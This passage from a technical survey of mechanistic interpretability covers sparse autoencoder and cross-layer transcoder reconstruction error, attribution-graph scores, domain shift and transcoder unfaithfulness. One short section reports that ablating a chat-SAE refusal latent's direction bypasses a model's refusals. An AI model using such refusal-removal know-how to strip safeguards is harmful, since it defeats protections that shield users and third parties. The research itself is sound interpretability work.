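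The new baseline is less informative for circuits than it may seem, because a random displacement adds something irrelevant to the activation, while an SAE reconstruction leaves something out. A reconstruction that drops the subject's number can have the same KL as a displacement that adds noise, but only the reconstruction leaves a gap in the explanation of verb agreement. Swapping errors between partner prompts is the more relevant test for a circuit, because it measures the effect on the behaviour that the analyst wants to explain.

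How much a smaller error would help may depend on the error's original length. Lee and Heimersheim scaled the SAE errors at layer 6 to different lengths and found that KL usually stayed low at first and then rose more steeply as the length increased. Heimersheim and Mendel had seen a similar plateau around real activations near the start of the network, which they attributed to the model suppressing small amounts of noise. If an error lies just beyond such a plateau, a modest reduction could remove most of its effect, whereas the same reduction in a much longer error would leave most of it. At equal length, the errors of ordinary SAEs with a lower L0 changed the predictions more. An analyst who chooses a low L0 to get a small circuit may therefore get an error that is more harmful for its length.

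### Width and the circuit test

No published study appears to repeat the circuit test on SAEs that differ only in width. The two suites that Marks and colleagues used differ greatly in relative width, but also in model, activation function and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of width. In the 2024 version of their paper, they mention that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits found with "qualitatively better SAEs". They give no figures, and those SAEs may have been better for reasons other than width.

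The method in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places SAEs in the residual stream only at intervals and learns which latents to keep instead of applying a threshold. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. Using fewer SAEs leaves fewer places for errors to accumulate, so an analyst may be able to reduce the damage without widening the dictionaries, but the layers in between remain unexplained.

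The missing experiment is feasible for MLPs, since *Gemma Scope* has MLP-output SAEs of two widths on Gemma 2 2B. A researcher could keep all the latents, replace only the MLP errors with their mean, and compare faithfulness at the two widths and a similar L0. With a fixed number of nodes instead, feature splitting could make a circuit look worse even if the dictionary had improved. If faithfulness rose with width, it would show that the wider dictionary had captured something the model uses for the task, which a fall in average error can't establish.

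## Replacing every MLP: cross-layer transcoders

Researchers usually test a circuit of SAE latents inside a model whose MLPs still work normally. Transcoders allow a harder test because they can replace the MLPs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model at once. With their widest dictionary, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Wider dictionaries improved this agreement and lowered the reconstruction error, but they did not make the model respond to interventions more like the original.

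### Equations and widths

Ameisen and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of that layer's latents are

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

and the reconstruction of the MLP output y_l adds up what all latents so far have written to it:

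ŷ_l = W_dec,1→l a_1 + W_dec,2→l a_2 + … + W_dec,l→l a_l

Each CLT latent has one encoder direction and a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. When several MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature, one latent can supply all their contributions, whereas per-layer transcoders need a latent at each of those layers.

Training minimises the squared error, summed over layers, plus the penalty

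λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d_i‖ × a_i)

where the sum runs over all latents, d_i joins all of latent i's decoder directions into one long vector, and c controls the steepness. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty barely grows once a latent is strongly active. It comes close to counting active latents, which gives training less reason to shrink their activations than a plain sum would.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on the 18-layer model, which they call 18L, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The CLTs had 300,000 to 10 million latents in total across all layers on 18L, and 300,000 to 30 million on Haiku. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, so its largest CLT averages about 590,000 latents for each of the model's 17 MLPs.

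The widest 18L dictionary had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. The widest Haiku dictionary had three times as many latents, with 235 active per token, but its error was nearly twice as high, at 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues report that error on 18L fell as the dictionaries widened at a roughly fixed L0, so the objection in *Cross-Layer TopK* that L0 changed along with width carries little weight there. On Haiku, they raised the sparsity penalty as the dictionaries widened, and both error and L0 fell. A lower L0 normally makes reconstruction harder, so the Haiku figures probably understate the benefit of width. A more serious problem is that the wider dictionaries also trained for more steps, almost in proportion to their number of latents, so the sweep can't separate the effect of width from that of longer training.

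### Running the model on reconstructions alone

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) reconstruction. Attention runs as usual. The CLT was trained on activations from the original model, but the first imperfect reconstruction changes the residual stream, so later layers of the CLT receive inputs unlike those in the training data.

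The error can grow in two ways. Take a per-layer transcoder TC and leave attention aside. If the residual stream already differs from the original x by δ, then after the next layer it differs by

δ_next = δ + [TC(x) − MLP(x)] + [TC(x + δ) − TC(x)]

FVU measures the ordinary reconstruction error, TC(x) − MLP(x). When computed on the original activations, it leaves out TC(x + δ) − TC(x), the change in output caused by the shifted input. This change can be large even when δ is small. Suppose a latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 1 and a raw value of 1.1. A shift that lowers the raw value by 0.2 turns the latent off, so its activation drops from 1.1 to 0. Later latents that depend on it may then turn off too.

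This problem should be somewhat smaller for a CLT, because its early latents read the residual stream before much error has built up and write directly to the later MLP outputs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models on random short passages from the Pile, excluding its books. To avoid trivial cases, they kept only passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Wider dictionaries matched the original's top token more often, and CLTs matched it more often than per-layer transcoders did. The CLT with 10 million latents matched it on 50% of the passages. Because the original was right on all of them, the replacement model was wrong on the other half.

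The filter probably lowers the figure, because confident predictions should be easier for a replacement model to reproduce. The mechanistic interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the result comes from one small model and short sequences, and that a softer measure such as KL divergence might lead to a different conclusion.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, varied how many MLPs they replaced. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and trained TopK dictionaries with k = 128 and 16 times as many latents per layer as the activations have dimensions. On the original activations, the CLT explained about 90% of the variance. They then ran the model on reconstructions in more and more of its 12 layers and measured how often it classified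 images from 100 categories correctly:

| MLPs replaced | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| last 2 | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| last 5 | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| last 9 | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| all 12 | 68.9% | 70.1% |

Compounding error would produce this decline. But each step also replaces earlier layers, which may be more sensitive to replacement, so the experiment doesn't isolate compounding. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs only at the token CLIP uses to summarize the image, accuracy stayed at 80.9%. The MLPs at all other tokens were intact, and attention could still bring information from those tokens to the summary token.

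The CLT also did no better than per-layer transcoders once most of the MLPs were replaced. Its advantage on 18L may therefore not hold for other models or measures.

### An exact match on one prompt

Because the replacement model differs so much from the original, Ameisen and colleagues do not trace circuits in it directly. For each prompt, they build a local replacement model by adding back the reconstruction error from the original run at every layer and token, and by fixing the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their original values. On that prompt, all activations and outputs then equal the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* builds the same kind of model from per-layer transcoders.

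The error terms guarantee this match even for a transcoder that always outputs zero, so the match is not evidence that the dictionary captures the computation.

The local replacement model can differ from the original model when the input changes. Suppose an MLP computes 3x and its transcoder computes 2x. At x = 1, the error is 1, so the local replacement model computes 2x + 1 and gives the correct value of 3. At x = 2, the MLP gives 6 but the local replacement model gives 5. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it further away.

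With attention and normalization fixed, each latent affects later ones linearly, and the researchers can draw these effects as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. As in the circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, the edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation multiplied by the strength of their connection. Here, that strength is the sum over all direct routes along the residual stream and through the fixed attention patterns. The edges into a latent sum to its value before the threshold. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG", the graph shows paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through latents for the word's first letter.

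An analyst traces such a graph backwards from the output. Every path ends at a prompt token or at an error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges. The error depends on the MLP's input, but the graph treats it as a constant. If an important step runs through an error node, the analyst can't trace what led to it.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. For both, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, then

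B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other node over paths of any length.

The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. All remaining influence starts at error nodes, so a score of 1 means that every path leads back to the prompt. The completeness score is the average share of direct input that does not come from error nodes, taken over all nodes with inputs and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

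Consider an invented graph in which the prompt feeds latent P, P feeds latent Q, and Q feeds the output:

| Node | Share from tokens and latents | Share from errors | Influence on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent P | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Latent Q | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Output | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50. The completeness score is

(0.63 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.63 + 0.9 + 1) = 0.80

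Latents and tokens supply most of the input at every step, but only half of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt.

On 18L, Ameisen and colleagues computed both scores for 260 prompts. The scores rose substantially with width, but each increase helped less than the one before. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT helped more than widening did. For example, the model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With 10 million latents, the CLT's graph for this prompt had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78.

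The completeness scores are almost equal, so the large gap in replacement score may come mostly from path length. On another prompt, about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If every node took 80% of its input from tokens and latents, completeness would be 0.80 in both cases, but the replacement scores would be about 0.60 and 0.44. A CLT can therefore score higher without reconstructing any step better. The shorter path may also be wrong, since a CLT can skip intermediate steps that the model performs.

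Taking absolute values creates another problem. Suppose two latents contribute +10 and −10 to a node and an error contributes +1. The latents account for 20 of the 21 units, or 95%. But they cancel out, so the net input comes entirely from the error. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone can read the graph. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a graph built from all of the model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.

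These scores also describe unpruned graphs, which are too large to read. Researchers keep only the most influential nodes, and the scores drop if the removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show a graph with 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. At their default setting, the graph has 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

### Perturbation tests

A graph predicts the effects of changing a latent, and Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions in the original model. For example, the graph for Haiku adding 36 and 59 has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the output changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place but kept the tens digit. Reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but the same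 reasoning predicts 92.

In many of these experiments, setting a latent to zero was not enough to change the model's answer, and they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on 20 prompts, removing each latent in turn. A latent's influence in the graph predicted the effect of its removal on the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of latents, the influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They acknowledge that part of this agreement is built in. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another follows almost automatically from the weights, so only the indirect effects test the graph.

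A stricter test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The researchers made the same change to the activations of both models and compared how it spread through later layers. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction of the changes about as well as cross-layer transcoders. Their squared error was lower after one layer but accumulated slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

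Wider CLTs did worse on this test. The direction of the changes agreed slightly less with the original model, and their size deviated more. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization denominators cause much of the deviation in size, because in the original model a larger activation also raises the denominator, which limits its effect. That would explain the errors in size, but not why wider dictionaries also did slightly worse on direction. All of this evidence comes from one small model, but it shows that a dictionary can improve on reconstruction error, top-token agreement and both graph scores without becoming a better guide to how the model responds to changes.

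### What the error nodes hide

Ameisen and colleagues list reconstruction error among the main limitations of their method. They attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to have a latent for every concept the model may know, which implies that widening them further would reduce the error.

In their clearest failure, a user asks for malware in text with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refuses. Refusal-related latents are active at the start of the answer, but almost all nodes on the scrambled text are error nodes, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal. They do not find this surprising, because the prompt differs so much from typical text, but it is also the kind of prompt a safety researcher would want to explain.

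Widening the CLT has a drawback here as well, because its latents become more specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A narrower CLT would have more general latents but would leave more of the computation in error nodes. The researchers deal with the specific latents by grouping related ones by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes it harder to compare mechanisms across prompts.

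Other gaps never appear as error nodes. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that information came from the correct option, but not why attention selected that option, which is the part that needs explaining. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so neither score reflects this gap.

### CLTs on open models

The largest CLTs described in papers are not public, but other researchers have trained smaller ones on open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) releases software for training them and lists a few early uses, including a 2025 replication of the mechanism behind GPT-2's completion of year ranges. The paper's own CLTs, trained on GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, explained about 70 to 80% of the variance, with replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness around 0.95. The Llama CLT has 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers.

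*Cross-Layer TopK* gives scores for CLTs on Qwen3-8B, averaged over 100 prompts. The study kept only prompts whose next token was fairly rare, had not appeared earlier in the prompt, and was one the model predicted correctly without being too certain. All the dictionaries have 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers:

| How latents become active | L0 | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
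| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

JumpReLU has by far the highest error but does better on both scores than TopK within each layer. The study attributes this to JumpReLU's larger number of active latents, which gives influence more paths around error nodes. Error and score are also weakly linked across the two open projects. The CLTs of Draye and colleagues have an FVU similar to that of the Qwen3-8B CLTs but much higher replacement scores. Fewer layers and the choice of prompts may each explain part of that difference. Draye and colleagues also tried to train a CLT directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

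The average FVU hides large differences between layers. With 10 latents active in every layer, the error on Qwen3-8B was 5 to 12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Applying TopK across all layers gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 latents and the last layer fewer than one on average. This lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and raised it in the last nine layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues also found the highest error in the middle layers of CLIP. Both measurements contradict the statement by Barez and colleagues that middle layers often have higher fidelity. For a circuit on Qwen3-8B that depends on the middle layers, the errors will be much larger than the 27% average.

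CLTs are hard to widen because each latent needs many parameters. In a model with 36 layers, a CLT latent needs on average almost ten times as many parameters as a per-layer transcoder latent, according to the parameter count that Barez and colleagues give. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs still matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because they needed far fewer latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports FVU at three widths but graph scores only for the widest. Scoring the two narrower dictionaries on the same prompts would show whether width alone, at a fixed L0 and with equal training, moves influence from error nodes to latents.

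## Text and facts the dictionary was not trained on

A dictionary learns to reconstruct one model's activations on one collection of text, and it can fail when either changes. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited a single fact in Gemma 2 2B, left its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) unchanged, and compared attribution graphs from before and after the edit. On prompts about that fact, error nodes took over much of the influence on the output, and part of this failure would occur at any dictionary width.

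### One changed fact

The CLT has about 426,000 latents, or roughly 16,000 for each of the model's 26 layers. Friedman and Song changed facts by adjusting the MLP weights in layers 3 to 10 with an existing method called MEMIT. In their main example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They made 20 edits, each in a fresh copy of the model, and scored prompts about the edited fact, paraphrases of those prompts, and prompts about neighbouring facts. A neighbouring fact has the same original answer but a different subject, such as another landmark in Paris.

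On edited prompts, the replacement score (the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt) fell by a median of about 0.3. The completeness score (the average share of a node's direct input that does not come from errors) fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on neighbouring prompts, so the edit had not damaged the graphs in general.

The replacement score compounds losses along a path, while completeness averages them, so a single badly reconstructed step can produce a gap like this. Suppose five nodes in a row lead from the prompt to the output, and each takes 5% of its input from errors. The replacement score is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, and completeness is 0.95. If errors supply 40% of the first node's input and the other nodes stay the same, the replacement score drops to 0.49 but completeness only to 0.89. Small losses at every step would also produce a gap, though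 a somewhat smaller one in this example.

Friedman and Song interpret the gap as error nodes absorbing what the CLT can no longer model, though they acknowledge inferring this from two aggregate scores. The design of a CLT supports their interpretation. At layer 3, the first edited layer, the MLP receives the same input as before the edit but gives a different output. The CLT's reconstruction depends only on the input, so it stays the same and the whole change goes into the error node. This would happen with a CLT of any width trained on the original model.

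An edit changes the residual stream that later layers receive, and the CLT's latents can respond to that change. After the Eiffel Tower edit, a latent in layer 20 that responds to phrases like "in Rome, Italy" became active, as did others for Roman mythology and the papacy. The graph can therefore show the new answer in the later layers while error nodes hide part of the step that introduced it. The graph also contains many irrelevant latents. Across 500 edits, about 94% of the latents in the edited model's graph had been inactive before the edit, but only 14% changed by more than latents normally did on neighbouring prompts.

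Friedman and Song also fine-tuned the CLT on the edited model's activations over general Wikipedia text, but this did not restore the replacement score. The test was weak because they stopped training once the CLT preserved the edited model's predictions on general text as well as the original CLT had preserved the original model's. A single edit hardly affects general text, so all 20 runs stopped at the first check, after 100 steps and about 181,000 tokens. Training on text about the edited fact would be a much better test of whether new data can repair the CLT.

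With ten facts edited into one model, the replacement score on edited prompts fell further, from 0.47 to 0.36. It then stayed near 0.35 as the number of edits rose to a thousand.

### New domains and chat models

Unfamiliar text raises the error even when the model stays the same. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* raised the model's loss least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. The Google DeepMind team suspects they did worst on Europarl because the training text was mostly English.

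Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured a similar failure and tried to repair it. They trained an SAE on the residual stream after layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B, using educational web text. It explained 71.9% of the variance on such text but only 45.5% on Russian. They then froze the SAE and trained 1,024 additional latents to predict its error on a billion tokens of Russian. The two together explained 72.5%, with about five more active latents per token.

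This repair adds both width and new data. For transcripts of United Nations debates, Koriagin and colleagues also retrained the original SAE without adding any latents, which helps to separate the two:

| SAE | Variance explained, UN debates | Variance explained, general text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Original plus 1,024 latents trained on debates | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| Original width, all latents retrained on debates | 85.0% | 51.5% |

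Retraining the SAE on new data at its original width helped more on the debates than the extra latents did, but it made the SAE much worse on general text. The extra width mainly let the SAE learn the new domain without losing the old one.

Koriagin and colleagues also added 1,024 latents to a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B that had 32,768, making it 3% wider. On chemistry text, its unexplained variance fell by a third, from 44.9% to 29.8%. The effect of width alone would probably be small, since the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted on GPT-4 predicts that widening a dictionary by 3% lowers its average error by less than 1%. Koriagin and colleagues did not isolate this effect by training 1,024 extra latents on general text.

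The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues also outperformed general SAEs of the same width. Some of that advantage may come from formatting, because the researchers converted all their medical questions to a single layout that general training text would rarely contain.

Average error can understate how much the training data matters for a particular behaviour. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs on the residual stream at layer 13 of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and the other on chat conversations. Each has 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. On chats, the chat SAE explained modestly more of the variance than the web SAE (81% compared with 75%) while using fewer latents per token.

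The difference was much larger for refusal. The refusal direction here is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The web SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct it better than the chat SAE did with one. Removing that one latent's direction from the model also bypassed more refusals than removing the closest direction in the web SAE.

Harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a latent for them would have reduced the web SAE's training loss very little. A wider SAE might learn one. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* proposes testing this on the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, which have up to a million latents, but does not run the test. The results come from one small model and one SAE per dataset.

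The training text mattered more than which model the activations came from. An SAE trained on the base model's activations over chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations over web text. *Gemma Scope* also reports that SAEs transfer well from base to chat models. Inserting residual-stream SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version raised the loss almost as little as inserting SAEs trained on the chat version.

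The base SAEs compared less well on FVU. The team suggests that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, the small rise in loss is weak reassurance for an analyst studying refusal, who may need those new features.

SAEs still work after chat training even though one edited fact disrupts a CLT, partly because an SAE receives the changed activation as its input, while a CLT has to predict an MLP output that the edit has changed. Average loss can also hide failures on individual facts. None of these transfer experiments used transcoders, so they provide little evidence about whether a base model's transcoders would work on its chat version.

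Even when an SAE reconstructs activations on new text well, its latents may not track the same properties as before. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined Gemma 2 SAE latents that indicate whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to questions from other domains.

### First tokens and very large activations

The first token of a text, usually a special start marker, often has a much longer activation vector than the others. The usual explanation is that an attention head's weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend somewhere even when there is nothing useful to retrieve. Every later token can attend to the first one, which makes it a convenient default. During training, models learn to give this token a few very large values that attract attention, while the heads copy little from it.

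Such activations can dominate a dictionary's training. In a passage of 1,024 tokens, an activation 50 times as long as each of the others has 2,500 times the squared length of each, which is more than twice the total for the other 1,023. *Gemma Scope* divides all activations by the same constant, which leaves their relative lengths unchanged, so it excludes start, end and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. For the SAEs trained on the chat model, it also excludes the fixed text before the user's message, where activations are much longer. Gao and colleagues instead scaled every activation to the same length.

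Average errors that exclude these tokens do not measure how badly a dictionary reconstructs them. The error can be extreme, as it was for the longest activations in *Size Doesn't Matter*. The start marker's activation at a given layer is the same in every text, because no earlier token can influence it. One latent could therefore reconstruct it, so fixing its error should not require a wider dictionary.

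If a dictionary can't reconstruct the first token, that token's contribution ends up in an error node, and the circuit is missing part of the explanation of when attention heads are effectively switched off. The graph also can't show why a head attended to the first token, because the attention patterns are held fixed. Running the model on a poor reconstruction of the first token could disturb every head that relies on that token. Researchers often avoid the problem by ignoring the first position. Friedman and Song, for example, left it out when they ranked the nodes of whole graphs as a baseline for their method.

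However, ignoring every special token would discard too much information. In the Qwen chat SAE, the latents most closely tied to refusal were active on formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests.

The first few tokens after the start marker are easier to reconstruct than later ones. *Gemma Scope* measured this with SAEs of about 131,000 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For the residual stream and attention outputs, it kept rising before levelling off. For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly, perhaps because MLPs mostly process local patterns that need little context. Circuit studies often use prompts of about ten tokens, so the final token of such a prompt may be among the hardest for an MLP dictionary to reconstruct.

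### New combinations of familiar features

A dictionary can also fail on text that combines features which appeared in its training data, but never together. Suppose three features have perpendicular directions a, b and c of length 1, and the training data contains only a + b and b + c. A dictionary with one latent for each sum reconstructs this data perfectly, with one active latent per input. On the new combination a + c, even the best mixture of the two latents leaves two thirds of the input's squared length as error. Adding latents would not push training on the same data to separate the features, because the training error is already zero.

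Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied such failures on artificial activations. They compressed sparse features of varying strength into fewer dimensions, left certain feature combinations out of the training data, and tested on those. To find out which part of an SAE fails, they compared its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each input separately.

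When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave FISTA the true feature directions, it recovered the features almost perfectly. A classifier using its output reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. The activations therefore still contained the information. When FISTA used the directions an SAE had learned, it did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder. Many of those directions were substantially wrong, and a better search can't correct them. The encoders also performed poorly, but the learned dictionary was the main limit. Similarly, Engels and colleagues found that a more careful search barely reduced the nonlinear error on Gemma 2 9B.

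More training examples did not close the gap for SAEs, but they helped a classical method that alternates between running FISTA and updating the directions. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, that method's match with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 (where 1 is perfect) by 1,000 examples. With 10,000 features, the match fell to about 0.3, so the method doesn't solve the problem at the scale of a language model. These experiments widened the dictionaries only as the number of features grew, so they don't show whether extra latents would help with a fixed set of features.

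Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the classical method on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. Text classifiers based on its latents averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The test did not hold out combinations of features, and the researchers know of no public benchmark for natural text that does. It is therefore unknown how much new combinations contribute to the error on real prompts.

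## Low error from the wrong computation

The failures described so far produce measurable error, at least on the affected inputs. But a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output almost exactly while computing it differently. Its error nodes are then small even though the circuit is wrong. SAEs carry less of this risk because they don't model the layer's computation.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of the problem. Olah presents the work as preliminary and says readers should place little confidence in it, but the example is simple enough to check by hand.

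### Memorising a repeated input

The network in the example takes the absolute value of every number in its input, using two ReLU neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each number in a training input is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder with a sparsity penalty learned the network's own neurons almost exactly.

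Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned a latent for p itself, with activation

z = ReLU(λ p · x − b)

and p as its decoder direction. The network has no such unit. It handles the three numbers in p separately, as it does on any other input.

Training favors this latent because of the sparsity penalty. For example, if we use only the first three numbers and set λ = 1 and b = 2, then p · x is 3 on p, so the latent has an activation of 1 and writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. A faithful transcoder also has zero error on p, but it needs three active latents instead of one, so its sparsity penalty is higher.

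The latents for single numbers must now stay inactive on p, or the output would be too large. In Olah's experiment, these latents rotated, which kept them inactive on p. For example, the latent for the first number might read x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃, which is 1 on the input (1, 0, 0) but −0.2 on p. With similar latents for the other two numbers, the transcoder turns (1, 1, 0) into (0.4, 0.4, 0). If such inputs are rare in training, this mistake barely affects the average error.

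Memorisation depended on the amount of repetition times the strength of the sparsity penalty, so it required both. Olah adds that a latent for p would be correct if the network itself had memorised p.

He did not report a width sweep. Two latents per number already give zero error, so a wider dictionary can't reconstruct better than the faithful solution. It would have room to memorise more repeated inputs, though this is inferred rather than measured.

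### Comparing derivatives

The faithful and the memorising transcoder give the same output on p but respond differently to small changes in it. If the first number drops by 0.1, the network's output changes from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1). In the memorising transcoder, p · x drops to 2.9 and the activation to 0.9, so all three outputs fall to 0.9 when only the first should.

The Jacobian records these responses, with one entry for the effect of each input number on each output number. For the first three numbers at p, the network's Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The memorising transcoder's has 1 in all nine places. Olah proposes adding the squared difference to the training loss:

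‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here that is 6, one for each wrong entry. In a language model the full matrix has millions of entries, so he estimates the penalty from a random vector v:

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, this example gives 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, as it should be. Backpropagation gives each product with little compute.

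The penalty removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three single numbers stayed slightly rotated. Olah warns that a transcoder might satisfy the penalty artificially, using latents with large weights but very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so they add little to a penalty on the sum of activations, yet they change the Jacobian a great deal. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian includes small responses belonging to those other features, which a sparse description should leave out.

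A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active latent, so its rank (the number of independent directions in which the output can change) can't exceed the number of active latents. At p, the memorising transcoder's Jacobian has rank 1, while the network's has rank 3. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, points out this limit and compares the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in 18L, the model on which Ameisen and colleagues tested their CLTs. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew.

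This is the most direct measurement of how scale affects faithfulness, and it agrees with the perturbation test, in which wider CLTs did slightly worse. The rank limit can't explain the result, because at a fixed L0 the limit is the same at every width. However, the result is preliminary and comes from one small model. In a related experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same researchers increased training steps along with the number of latents. If they did so here too, width may not be the cause. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured Jacobians, on Gemma 3, and found that in late layers transcoders matched the MLP less well than sparsified neurons did.

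### Known neurons and lookup tables

The transcoder in *Sparse Transformer* could have copied the small language model's MLP perfectly, because it had the same width and the same sparsity of eight active units per token. It reached a low normalized error of 0.01, but the output directions of the MLP's known neurons had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with their closest latents.

This average counts every neuron equally, while the error depends mostly on neurons that are often or strongly active. Some of the gap may therefore come from rarely active neurons that the transcoder failed to capture, and a wider one might capture them. The study didn't test this because it kept the width fixed.

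The same study trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. The dense MLP's error was 0.078, although its typical neuron mixed the roles of about 150 of the original neurons. Two layers can therefore compute nearly the same function with very different neurons.

Arithmetic is a possible example in larger models. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show latents for particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A table of this kind for last digits has 100 entries, and it can give the right answer on every prompt without showing the rule that connects them.

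Olah distinguishes transcoders that have the wrong mechanism from those that split the right one into needlessly many pieces, and he considers the second problem less serious. It is unclear which problem the addition latents have. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call the lookup table accurate in some sense, but expect that covering all of a model's computation this way would take an astronomical number of latents. If they are right, widening the dictionary lowers the error by adding entries to the table, but the transcoder gets no closer to representing the rule. Nobody appears to have tested this with a width sweep.

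### How a CLT can skip a step

Olah thinks a transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the MLP's, because the transcoder has to match each MLP's real output after a single nonlinear step. He compares this to two sorting programs whose memory must be identical after every operation, which probably forces them to use the same algorithm.

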